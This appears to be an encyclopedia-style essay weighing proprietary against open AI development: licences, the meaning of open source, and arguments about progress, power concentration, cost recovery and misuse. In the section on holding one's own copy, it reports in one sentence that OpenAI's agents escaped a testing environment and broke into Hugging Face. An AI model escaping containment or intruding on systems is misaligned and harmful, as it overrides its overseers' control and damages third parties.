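# Proprietary and non-proprietary AI development: effects on progress, the distribution of capability, and safety

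## What proprietary and non-proprietary AI development are

The main product of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. In proprietary development, the developer uses secrecy, patents, licences or restricted access to keep others from its methods, code, data or weights, and makes money from that exclusivity. In non-proprietary development, others may freely use, copy and build on what the developer produces. People disagree about which approach is better because they disagree about how each affects the pace of progress, who gains capability, competition between developers, misuse and outside scrutiny, and about whether either approach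 can last.

Whether a developer is proprietary or non-proprietary depends on what it shares, on what terms others may use it, and who profits. A developer can be proprietary in one respect and not in another. For example, a company may publish all its research papers but patent the inventions in them, which restricts how others can use what it shares. Another may give its model away and earn money from the cloud servers on which customers run it. Economists call the servers a complementary asset, meaning something the company sells that gains value when it gives the model away.

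### What a developer can share

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was to his knowledge the first academic work directly on the question. He distinguished between openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals.

A developer that is open about its science publishes its algorithms and findings, so that a competent reader can redo the work at their own expense. Releasing the code saves the reader much of that effort. A developer can also share the data its model learns from, though Bostrom thought that many data sets mattered mainly to one application, and noted that privacy can hinder sharing. It can share its safety techniques, which are methods for keeping a system under control. Openness about capabilities means telling outsiders what a system can do now and what the developer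 expects next. Openness about goals includes the organisation's plans and how it governs itself.

Bostrom's list is dated in that it omits model weights. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University judges whether a model is open mainly by the availability of its weights, because a person who downloads them gets a finished model without paying to develop one.

Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". He pointed out that even the most open laboratories of his day were far from fully open, since they could have put always-on cameras and microphones in their offices or hired out their staff as consultants to rival groups. Access to a model's weights also varies by degree. A developer can keep a model entirely to itself, let outsiders query it over the internet, or let them download it. In *Opening the Scope of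 Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) observe that only a download gives the user privacy and independence from the provider.

The dimensions of openness need separate treatment because they can have opposite effects. Bostrom's example is nationalisation. If developers are open about capabilities, a government can see when and where to take over a leading project. If they are open about science and code, the work spreads across many groups and countries and becomes harder for a government to seize. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, the legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma reach a similar view from a regulatory perspective. They propose a matrix of components (data, model artefacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure), each with its own scale, though they leave out the goals and forecasts that Bostrom included.

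### How developers keep others out

Most of what an AI developer produces is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an algorithm, a piece of code or a set of weights leaves no less of it for others. The developer can therefore supply it to more people at very little extra cost. Computing power is different, since a chip processing one customer's request has less capacity for another's. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) objects to easy comparisons between large models and free software because a large model, unlike a software library, needs costly processors for as long as people use it.

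A good is excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. It is hard to exclude people from using an idea once it is out, and an innovator who cannot exclude anyone may capture little of the idea's value. Economists call the share the innovator does capture the idea's appropriability. *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out several legal ways to raise it. Copyright covers the expression of an idea, such as source code and documentation. It arises automatically, so software is proprietary unless its author decides otherwise, as Nobel and colleagues stress. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time over something novel, useful and non-obvious, which in some cases includes an AI algorithm or architecture. Trade-secret law protects information that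 is valuable because others do not know it, such as training data, the settings of a training run, or the design of a data centre. A licence lets somebody else use the property, for a royalty or on other conditions, while the owner keeps title.

Paid access excludes people through technical as well as legal means. The customer sends a request to an application programming interface (API), the developer's computers run the model, and the customer receives only the answer. Because the weights stay on those computers, the developer can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them, and correct a fault for everyone at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes these as powers that a developer gives up when it releases weights.

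Publishing a technology is different from permitting others to use it, as patents show. An inventor must publish how an invention works to patent it, but nobody else may use it without the owner's permission until the patent expires. A laboratory could therefore give up trade secrecy entirely and still be proprietary. Bostrom adds that patenting can also cause some secrecy, because a developer who plans to file for a patent may hide unfinished work until it is ready.

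AI development can also be secret without being commercial. A government that built advanced AI in a classified programme would share nothing and sell nothing, and its return would be military or political advantage. Arguments about monopoly profits barely apply to such a project. State funding does not imply secrecy. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that France, under its 2021 national AI strategy, funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a freely available machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads.

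### Licences and the meaning of "open source"

"Open source" had a settled meaning among programmers long before AI developers borrowed the term. In the 1980s, the free software movement demanded that everyone be free to run, study, modify and share code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, promoted much the same practices to businesses, with less emphasis on politics, and approved licences that met its definition. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, let people reuse code in almost any product. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Some companies publish their code without granting any of these freedoms. Such software is called "source-available" and is still proprietary.

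A trained model does not fit this scheme, because nobody writes its weights by hand and it is unclear what its "source" is. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published in October 2024, carries over the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. To make modification possible, it requires developers to release the weights, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, and all the training data they may lawfully share. Developers must also disclose where to find any data that others can inspect or buy. For data they cannot share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough.

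That last concession is the main point of dispute. OSI argues that practitioners who modify a trained model do not usually go back to the original data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a small niche of systems trainable on open data alone. Critics reply, as Smith and colleagues report, that the weights encode statistical properties of the data, so the data is equivalent to the source code of ordinary software. The weights and training code are enough to adapt a model, but rebuilding it or finding out where a bias came from requires the data. A model that a hospital trained partly on patient records could meet OSI's definition without being fully open, since no outsider could reproduce it.

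Many well-known models fail even the looser test. When OSI's volunteers tried out the definition, five models passed, including OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, X's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. OSI cautions that these results are not certifications.

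Most downloadable AI models are more accurately called "open-weight" than open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the two terms are often confused. Meta, for example, published the code for running its Llama models but withheld the code for training them, and attached restrictive conditions. ICLE notes that the Llama 3 licence allowed users to modify and redistribute the model but not to use it to improve a competing language model. Other developers use the Open Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL), which forbid certain harmful applications. These restrictions put the licences outside OSI's definition of open source, even though they are meant to prevent harm.

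It is uncertain how much force such conditions have. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the enforceability of licence terms on open-weight models is often limited. OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers weights. An honest company can learn from a licence what it may do with a downloaded model, but the licence does little to stop anyone who intends to ignore it.

Some researchers grade how open a release is, because a yes-or-no label leaves out so much. The Model Openness Framework, described in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), grades a model by how many components the developer has released and how permissive each one's licence is. Its three tiers are Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the training data, and R1 qualified for Open Model, the most basic tier.

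### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

Bostrom considers whether AI should be open separately for a single laboratory and for a whole industry. For the industry, he considers a general rule, which could be a change in patent law, a regulation, or a cultural norm strong enough to push all developers the same way. Such a rule lowers what every developer can expect to earn from new ideas, so developers may invest less in finding them.

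A laboratory that voluntarily opens its work does not change its rivals' legal rights. Bostrom thinks the loss of incentive can then mostly be set aside, provided that the money the laboratory forgoes would not otherwise have funded research. That condition is hard to meet for a company that funds its next model from sales of the last. If one company prospers while giving its models away, that is weak evidence about a law requiring all its competitors to do the same, because the law would remove rights that voluntary openness leaves intact.

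### The charge that "open" AI is closed in practice

Critics use the word "open-washing" for marketing a model as open while withholding what outsiders would need to examine or reuse it. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West took the criticism further in 2024. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) restates their argument that even a maximally open model does not let people participate meaningfully as long as a few firms hold the capacity to train large models and the computers to run them. On this view, a release changes what the developer shares but has little effect on who profits.

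After releasing a model, a commercial provider learns from its users' requests and ratings and seldom shares what it learns. *If open source is to win, it must go public* describes this advantage as compounding. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that closed models take 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open models cost a sixth as much to deploy.

Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the cloud by studying llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary computers. It can store each weight in as few as four bits, so a model with seven billion weights fits in an ordinary computer's memory. The researchers collected 7,681 accepted code contributions up to March 2026 and traced the contributors' employers. The share from independent individuals fell from roughly 65% in the earliest quarters to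 about 30% by 2026, as hardware makers, model companies and the core team did more of the work. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, which runs the main distribution site for open models. Lee and colleagues conclude that control has moved to whoever maintains the tools.

The counts support a narrower claim than that because, as the researchers acknowledge, they measure engineering effort. Users may have lost nothing so far even as the corporate share has grown, because the program is still open source and still runs on a laptop. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, found that members judge openness by what they can do with the weights and care less about formal definitions, so even a partly open release is worth a good deal to them. The charge seems right about who can train the largest models and who earns the money,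 but it is much weaker about who can run and adapt a model, since people with modest equipment do both.

### From open publication to a mixed field

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. OpenAI, which began in 2015, had made openness part of its brand. But many companies whose work was closer to products kept it to themselves.

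OpenAI moved away from open release over successive language models. In 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. In 2020 it gave outsiders only controlled access to GPT-3. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats this decision as a fork in the field's history because it prompted EleutherAI and others to try to replicate the model. In February 2023 OpenAI said that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". GPT-4 followed a month later and, according to a 2024 Chatham House essay arguing for open-source AI, took the company even further from open release. Critics quoted in the essay suspected that commercial motives mattered as much as safety.

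Other developers took a more open approach. In July 2022 the BigScience consortium of over 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, a model comparable to GPT-3 that works in 46 languages, along with its code and details of its training data. Meta's first Llama models followed in 2023 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Mistral, a French company, launched in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, but by early 2024 it had decided not to open-source its latest model, Mistral Large. By 2026 Z.AI, which describes one of its models as China's first open-source model with a trillion parameters, was co-writing rules for releasing weights safely. Developers can change their approach between releases, so the examples below include dates.

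| Developer | What it shares | On what terms | Who can earn from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 (closed, 2023) | The model's answers, without the weights | Access through OpenAI's service | OpenAI, and customers who build on the service |
| Z.AI (open-weight, 2026) | Model weights | Download, under a licence | Z.AI and others who run the weights |
| Ai2, with OLMo (fully open, 2024) | Weights, code, data and documentation | Terms that passed OSI's trial | Anyone; Ai2 is a non-profit |
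| Mistral (both, 2024) | Weights of Mixtral, but not of Mistral Large | Download for Mixtral, controlled access for Mistral Large | Many firms for Mixtral, chiefly Mistral for Mistral Large |

Mistral's change of course also shows that releasing a model is irreversible but does not commit the developer to releasing later ones. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open-weight one, because other people already have copies. Everyone who downloaded Mixtral still has it, but they gained no right to Mistral Large. Bostrom argued in 2017 that if a developer can return to secrecy when its systems become powerful enough to matter, its present openness is not a credible promise to share them.

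## The case for open development as the default

People who favour open development as the default think that developers should normally publish what they make, and that anyone who wants to withhold a model, or stop others from releasing one, should have to justify it. This position allows exceptions, and few large companies reject it outright. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions that the Trump administration had considered placing on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so days later (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, though it also opposed a blanket ban (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). The current disagreement is about how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep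 it closed.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers who share their work spare others from repeating it, so the whole field advances faster and at less cost.
2. AI is becoming a general technology through which people work and get information. Wide access prevents a few firms or states from controlling it.
3. When more people can examine a system, they find and repair more of its flaws.
4. People who hold their own copy of a model can adapt it, inspect it and keep using it, whatever its maker later decides.
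5. The harm that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools is usually smaller than these benefits.
6. Developers should therefore release their models and methods unless they have strong evidence that a particular release would do more harm than good.

The more harm open release adds, the more exceptions the default must allow. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said in a keynote at UN Open Source Week that people "very widely" overstate the dangers, according to the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). But the added harm depends on what a model can do, so a person may, as CSET points out, favour opening today's models and oppose opening more capable ones later.

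### Shared work and faster progress

LeCun made the efficiency argument in July 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. Asked whether open research would help China, he said that rivals would get the work anyway after a delay, while a country that closed its research would lose the improvements that others send back (Observer, *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension*, 2025).

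A university or small company that downloads a large model's weights doesn't have to train one from scratch. It can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on its own data, for a small part of the original cost. Closed developers benefit from shared work too. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* gives the example of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that helped OpenAI train GPT-3.

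How much repeated work a release prevents depends on what the developer includes. Developers who have only the weights can use the model, but to train a better one they must still rediscover the method. CSET warns that such limited releases may even increase redundant research. The efficiency argument is therefore stronger for fully open models, such as Ai2's OLMo, than for most open-weight releases.

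This claim is empirical, and advocates should give it up if openness reduced investment by more than it saved by avoiding repeated work. That could happen if customers chose free models and developers lost the revenue they needed to train new ones.

### Wide access and concentrated power

OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI is to give it to as many people as possible, so that no person or small group has powers the rest cannot match. Advocates of open development still use this argument. R Street describes OpenAI's founding aims as wider access to AI and lower existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. The founders' argument connects these aims by treating wide access as a way to reduce danger.

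Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made much the same argument in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do now. Likewise, the sole owner of a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, while universal access would let everyone strengthen their own defenses.

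These examples work because attackers and defenders use the same skills. A program that finds a hole in software can help the software's owner close it. Biology fits the argument less well, since a person who releases a pathogen can harm people whose own AI models give them no immediate protection. Zuckerberg grants that biological risk calls for "additional humility". He wants developers to keep reducing that risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He also says that if harmful cases begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", though by then the change might come too late for weights that were already public.

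The argument about power also doesn't specify what counts as access. Much of Zuckerberg's essay is about personal assistants that Meta would offer to billions of people, free or at low cost. A company can offer such assistants without releasing any weights. Concentrated power is a reason for open weights only if access through a company's servers leaves the company with too much control.

Whether open development spreads power is partly a question of fact. Advocates would have less reason to insist on open weights if competition among closed developers kept power spread out, or if open models mainly strengthened the few firms that own the most computing power. But the belief that concentrated power is bad in itself is a value judgement that data about AI markets could not refute.

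### Holding one's own copy

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) cites the order as a possible sign of more regulation to come. The government could cut off access because users reached the models through Anthropic. It would have had far more trouble taking away copies on people's own computers.

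A closed model may also be unavailable when someone urgently needs it. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Philip Rathle, of the software company Neo4j, says in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not access frontier models that were capable enough.

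People who have a copy of a model can also use it in ways its developer did not plan for. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* mentions that the film-maker Ben Affleck used open-weight models with his own data set on a recent film.

People can keep a model they have downloaded, almost by definition, but how much this benefits them is an empirical question. It would benefit them less if the best open models became too large for anyone but a cloud company to run, though users could still move the same model from one cloud company to another.

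### More people looking for flaws

Zuckerberg argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its weaknesses and users can easily upgrade to a fixed version. Mazin Gilbert, an executive director at the Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see an open model's flaws, but that this also lets people fix them.

Attackers can also inspect open code. R Street describes a March 2024 case in which a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for running large programs, exposed thousands of companies to attackers who could steal passwords, control servers remotely and corrupt AI models. R Street does not conclude that closed systems are safer, because flaws may stay hidden longer when fewer people work on a system.

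The comparison with software is also imperfect. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so examiners have to find a model's faults largely by experiment. A developer can publish a corrected model, but people who want the faulty one can keep it. The premise would no longer be defensible if attackers regularly exploited flaws in open models before others could repair them, and it would be much weaker if outsiders with controlled access to closed models found just as many flaws.

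### Liberty and efficiency

Programmers had a version of this debate decades ago. Richard Stallman, who started the GNU Project in 1983 to create a free operating system, thought users should be able to take part in developing the software they use. His argument was about users' freedom and would have held even if free software had been worse. R Street says his rigid position limited his influence with businesses and governments. Linux later won many of them over by showing that volunteers around the world could produce reliable software on a large scale. Advocates of open AI are similarly divided. In a workshop that Smith and colleagues ran, participants disagreed over whether openness is an end in itself or a means to other goals.

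LeCun makes both arguments. In his argument from liberty, he predicts that AI assistants will soon supply nearly all the information people receive. He says every assistant has biases, so people need many different ones, just as they need many newspapers. If a handful of American and Chinese companies owned them all, they could shape the culture, languages and politics of every other country. This argument does not require open AI to improve faster than closed AI, just as the usual case for a free press does not require it to speed up economic growth.

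He also compares limits on AI with limits on printing. In a November 2026 post, he likened the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* notes that the history is more complicated, since Aleppo had Arabic printing by 1706 and historians question some accounts of the earlier bans. The comparison also leaves out the main worry about open models, which is that a capable model can carry out some of the work of doing harm instead of only describing it, as a book does.

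An appeal to liberty does not by itself justify saying that developers should publish their models, because a company that keeps its work private is also exercising a freedom. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that neither open nor closed models are inherently better, and directs its argument at governments that might favour one over the other. That argument supports a right to release models but not a duty to do so. Advocates who believe in such a duty must also argue that private control of a general technology would leave everyone else too dependent on its owners.

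This argument about distribution would still hold if openness slowed progress somewhat, because people might accept slower progress in return for less dependence. But it would fail if open models became so poor that nobody chose them, and LeCun accepts that people "will just use the best system that's around". The open-weight lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one, therefore matters even to people who care only about liberty.

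LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI. Each country or institution would train a shared model on its own computers, using its own data. Participants would exchange only the model's parameters, so they could combine the results of their training without sharing the data. Each could then fine-tune the combined model for its own language and values. LeCun thinks such a model could surpass the proprietary ones. However, because all participants would use the same base model, any bias that fine-tuning failed to remove would reach all of them.

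### What the advocates want

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). It builds "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors how the physical world behaves. LeCun wants open research and more independence for countries other than the United States and China. He also thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence by themselves, so his company would probably lose little if others released such models for free.

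Zuckerberg has been less consistent. In a 2024 letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and said it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. By July 2025 he was more cautious about what Meta would release. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta then kept the weights of its Muse Spark model closed in 2026, citing safety. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that learned from Muse Spark, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In his essay, Zuckerberg gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, so he still expects to make exceptions.

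Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money elsewhere. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion in quarterly advertising revenue and notes that the essay never mentions advertising. Free models also undercut rivals that charge for theirs. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta may have returned to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, Meta might share less once it catches up.

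Nvidia's interest is simpler, because everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it and Nvidia makes most of them. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "Free AI should be great for chips." Nvidia would have less reason to support open models if they reduced total spending on computing, for example by leaving closed developers without enough money to buy its chips.

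Ai2's fully open releases let researchers rebuild or study a model. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's models, fears that new American rules could ban open source by accident or by design.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release some of the strongest open-weight models. They probably do this partly for commercial reasons, since a foreign company that would never send its data to servers in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers. Z.AI has helped write a framework for managing the risks of open weights, so it evidently accepts that some releases need limits.

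These advocates disagree about whose models the world should use. Zuckerberg wants American open models to lead and supports the chip export controls that slow Chinese developers. But he opposes restricting the use of foreign open models, because he thinks restrictions would leave people with worse AI and concentrate control of it.

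## The case for proprietary development at the frontier

Most people who defend proprietary development do so only for the frontier, the most capable AI systems at a given time. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, granted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and AI. CSET quotes their conclusion that open-sourcing some highly capable models, which they expected soon, "may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits".

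The leading closed developers make a similar distinction. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than its closed ones. OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later.

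The argument runs as follows:

1. Training a frontier model costs so much that investors will pay for it only if the developer can charge for exclusive access.
2. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, correct its faults and withdraw it. Nobody can do this for weights that others have downloaded.
3. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can spend part of its lead on making its models safer.
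4. Some models and methods would help hostile states or groups do great harm, and secrecy keeps these out of their hands, at least for a while.
5. Developers should therefore keep their most capable models, and the methods behind them, to themselves unless they have strong evidence that sharing is safe.

This puts the burden of proof on developers who want to release a model, whereas advocates of openness put it on those who want to withhold one. The premise about cost applies even to a harmless model, but the other three matter only if frontier models are dangerous.

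### Paying for frontier models

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training a model that costs one cent per request to run. If it publishes the weights, a cloud company that paid nothing for the training can sell the same model for slightly more than a cent. The developer has to match that price and never recovers its $10 billion. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how this kind of competition among companies that host Chinese open-weight models pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

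As early as 2020, when it offered GPT-3 only through an API, OpenAI gave revenue as a reason for closing its models. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) recalled that sales helped pay for its research, safety and policy work.

The sums have since grown much larger. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* equates to nearly 13 years of revenue at that pace. Almost all its revenue comes from AI, and more than 80% of the latest quarter's came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released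 each model's weights at launch, it would face competition from free copies just when the model was earning the most.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but this does not show that exclusive access fails to cover the costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss arose because the company's rising share price led it to revalue notes it had issued. By his reading, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The filing is therefore good evidence that investors will pay for frontier models when they expect exclusive returns.

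Companies may pay to develop models even if they do not keep them proprietary. Meta has advertising revenue to spend on models, and in October 2026 it released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and then the weights of another model three days later. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, an industry newsletter, says Meta makes no money directly from either. He argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge even if few customers switch to them. A closed developer can charge only for what its model does better than the best free one, so its returns depend on its rivals' releases as well as its own secrecy.

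Closed developers therefore have a commercial reason to want limits on open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Amodei replies that he has never aimed to shield his company from competition. He says that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would shield it from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

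### Control after release

OpenAI's other reason for offering GPT-3 through an API was that it could not predict how people would use the model. The API let it start with a few users, learn from what they did, and widen or narrow access later. With GPT-2, it had released progressively larger versions and published the full weights only after it saw no significant misuse. That worked, but a developer that discovers misuse after publishing the full weights can't withdraw them.

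In OpenAI's best example, hackers working for foreign governments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI and Microsoft detected the groups, studied their activity and disrupted it. OpenAI says this would have been impossible if it had released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without contacting the company. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how much the disruption hindered the hackers, who may have had other tools. It does show that hosting a model lets a developer learn about its users' attacks in a way that it can't if they download the model.

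OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its own open-weight model in July 2025, when it postponed the release for more safety tests. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning phased out (The Decoder, 2025).

Amodei doesn't conclude from this that every capable model must stay closed. He wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If such methods worked well enough, the premise about control would be a much weaker reason to keep models closed.

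### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months on extra tests and still release first. If it has published its methods or an earlier model's weights, rivals can catch up sooner and the developer has less time for those tests. This is why some people who care mainly about safety want the most careful developer to keep its work secret.

A lead makes caution easier, but the developer must still choose it, and Anthropic's finances show why that is difficult. Anthropic gets more than 80% of its revenue from models under six months old, so it loses sales whenever it delays the next one. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

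Both companies have nevertheless accepted some delay. Anthropic says it postponed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and OpenAI held back work on its most capable models in 2026. So the premise is at least sometimes true, though outsiders cannot easily tell how large a developer's lead is or how much of it the developer uses for safety.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile states and groups

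Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this fear applies whether or not such a government's models are open, because the government might train the most dangerous one in secret for its army and security services. He therefore asks for stricter chip export controls and for action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

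This explains his concern about what foreign governments build, but not why American companies should withhold their weights. One reason, drawn from CSET's analysis, is that a government that downloads an American model can adapt it with far fewer chips than it would need to train its own, so open weights could undo some of the effect of export controls.

Amodei also worries that small groups could misuse AI, especially in biology. He thinks a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. He therefore rejects the claim in Nvidia's open letter that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He presents this as a worry, not a finding, and wants tests to settle it.

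It is uncertain how long secrecy can help. In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI wrote that advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that state-backed hackers could break in, or that spies could get jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Beyond the Binary* notes another limit on secrecy, which is that one company can freely release, with hardly any evaluation, a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open.

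In its 2024 submission, OpenAI accepted that frontier capabilities would eventually spread widely, and proposed using the time before then to prepare. A developer could warn the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, or give them early access to a model, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it. On this view, secrecy is most useful when defenders know what is coming and have time to act. A developer that hid even the existence of a capability would waste much of that time.

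### Closed weights, closed research and private ownership

"Proprietary" covers three arrangements that are easy to confuse. A developer with closed weights does not let others download its model. A developer with closed research does not publish its findings and methods. A privately owned developer belongs to investors, who receive its profits, rather than to a government or the public. A company is still private in this sense after it sells shares on a stock exchange.

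| Reason | Closed weights | Closed research | Private ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the cost of training | Supports it for developers that live on sales | Supports it where rivals would copy the methods | Supports it only if public money is unavailable |
| Monitoring and withdrawing a model | Supports it | Gives no support | Gives no support, since a public body could host a model |
| Spending a lead on safety | Supports it | Supports it, except for safety findings that rivals could use | Gives no support |
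| Keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile groups | Supports it for dangerous models | Supports it for dangerous methods only | Gives no support, since a state can also keep secrets |

Google DeepMind is a clear example of research kept closed for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI to keep competitors from benefiting (recounted in Fortune, 2026). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* reports that, according to former researchers, the laboratory was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could exploit. The ability to withdraw a dangerous model doesn't justify these restrictions, because nobody can run a model by reading a paper about it.

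The policy may also harm DeepMind. Zeki, a firm that tracks where researchers work, suggests that the rules made the laboratory less attractive to research-minded staff. However, a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which also keeps its models closed, so secrecy can't be the only reason for the departures. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that less sharing would hold back innovation across the field.

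A developer may also have a commercial reason to keep an old model closed after the safety reason has weakened. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, says that the leading American laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Once equally capable models are free to download, keeping an old one closed does little to prevent misuse.

### The developer as judge of its own safety

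A proprietary developer decides for itself whether its model is safe, and it makes more money if it decides quickly. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI raise this objection themselves. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be released safely, and researchers said they feared executives would put profit first.

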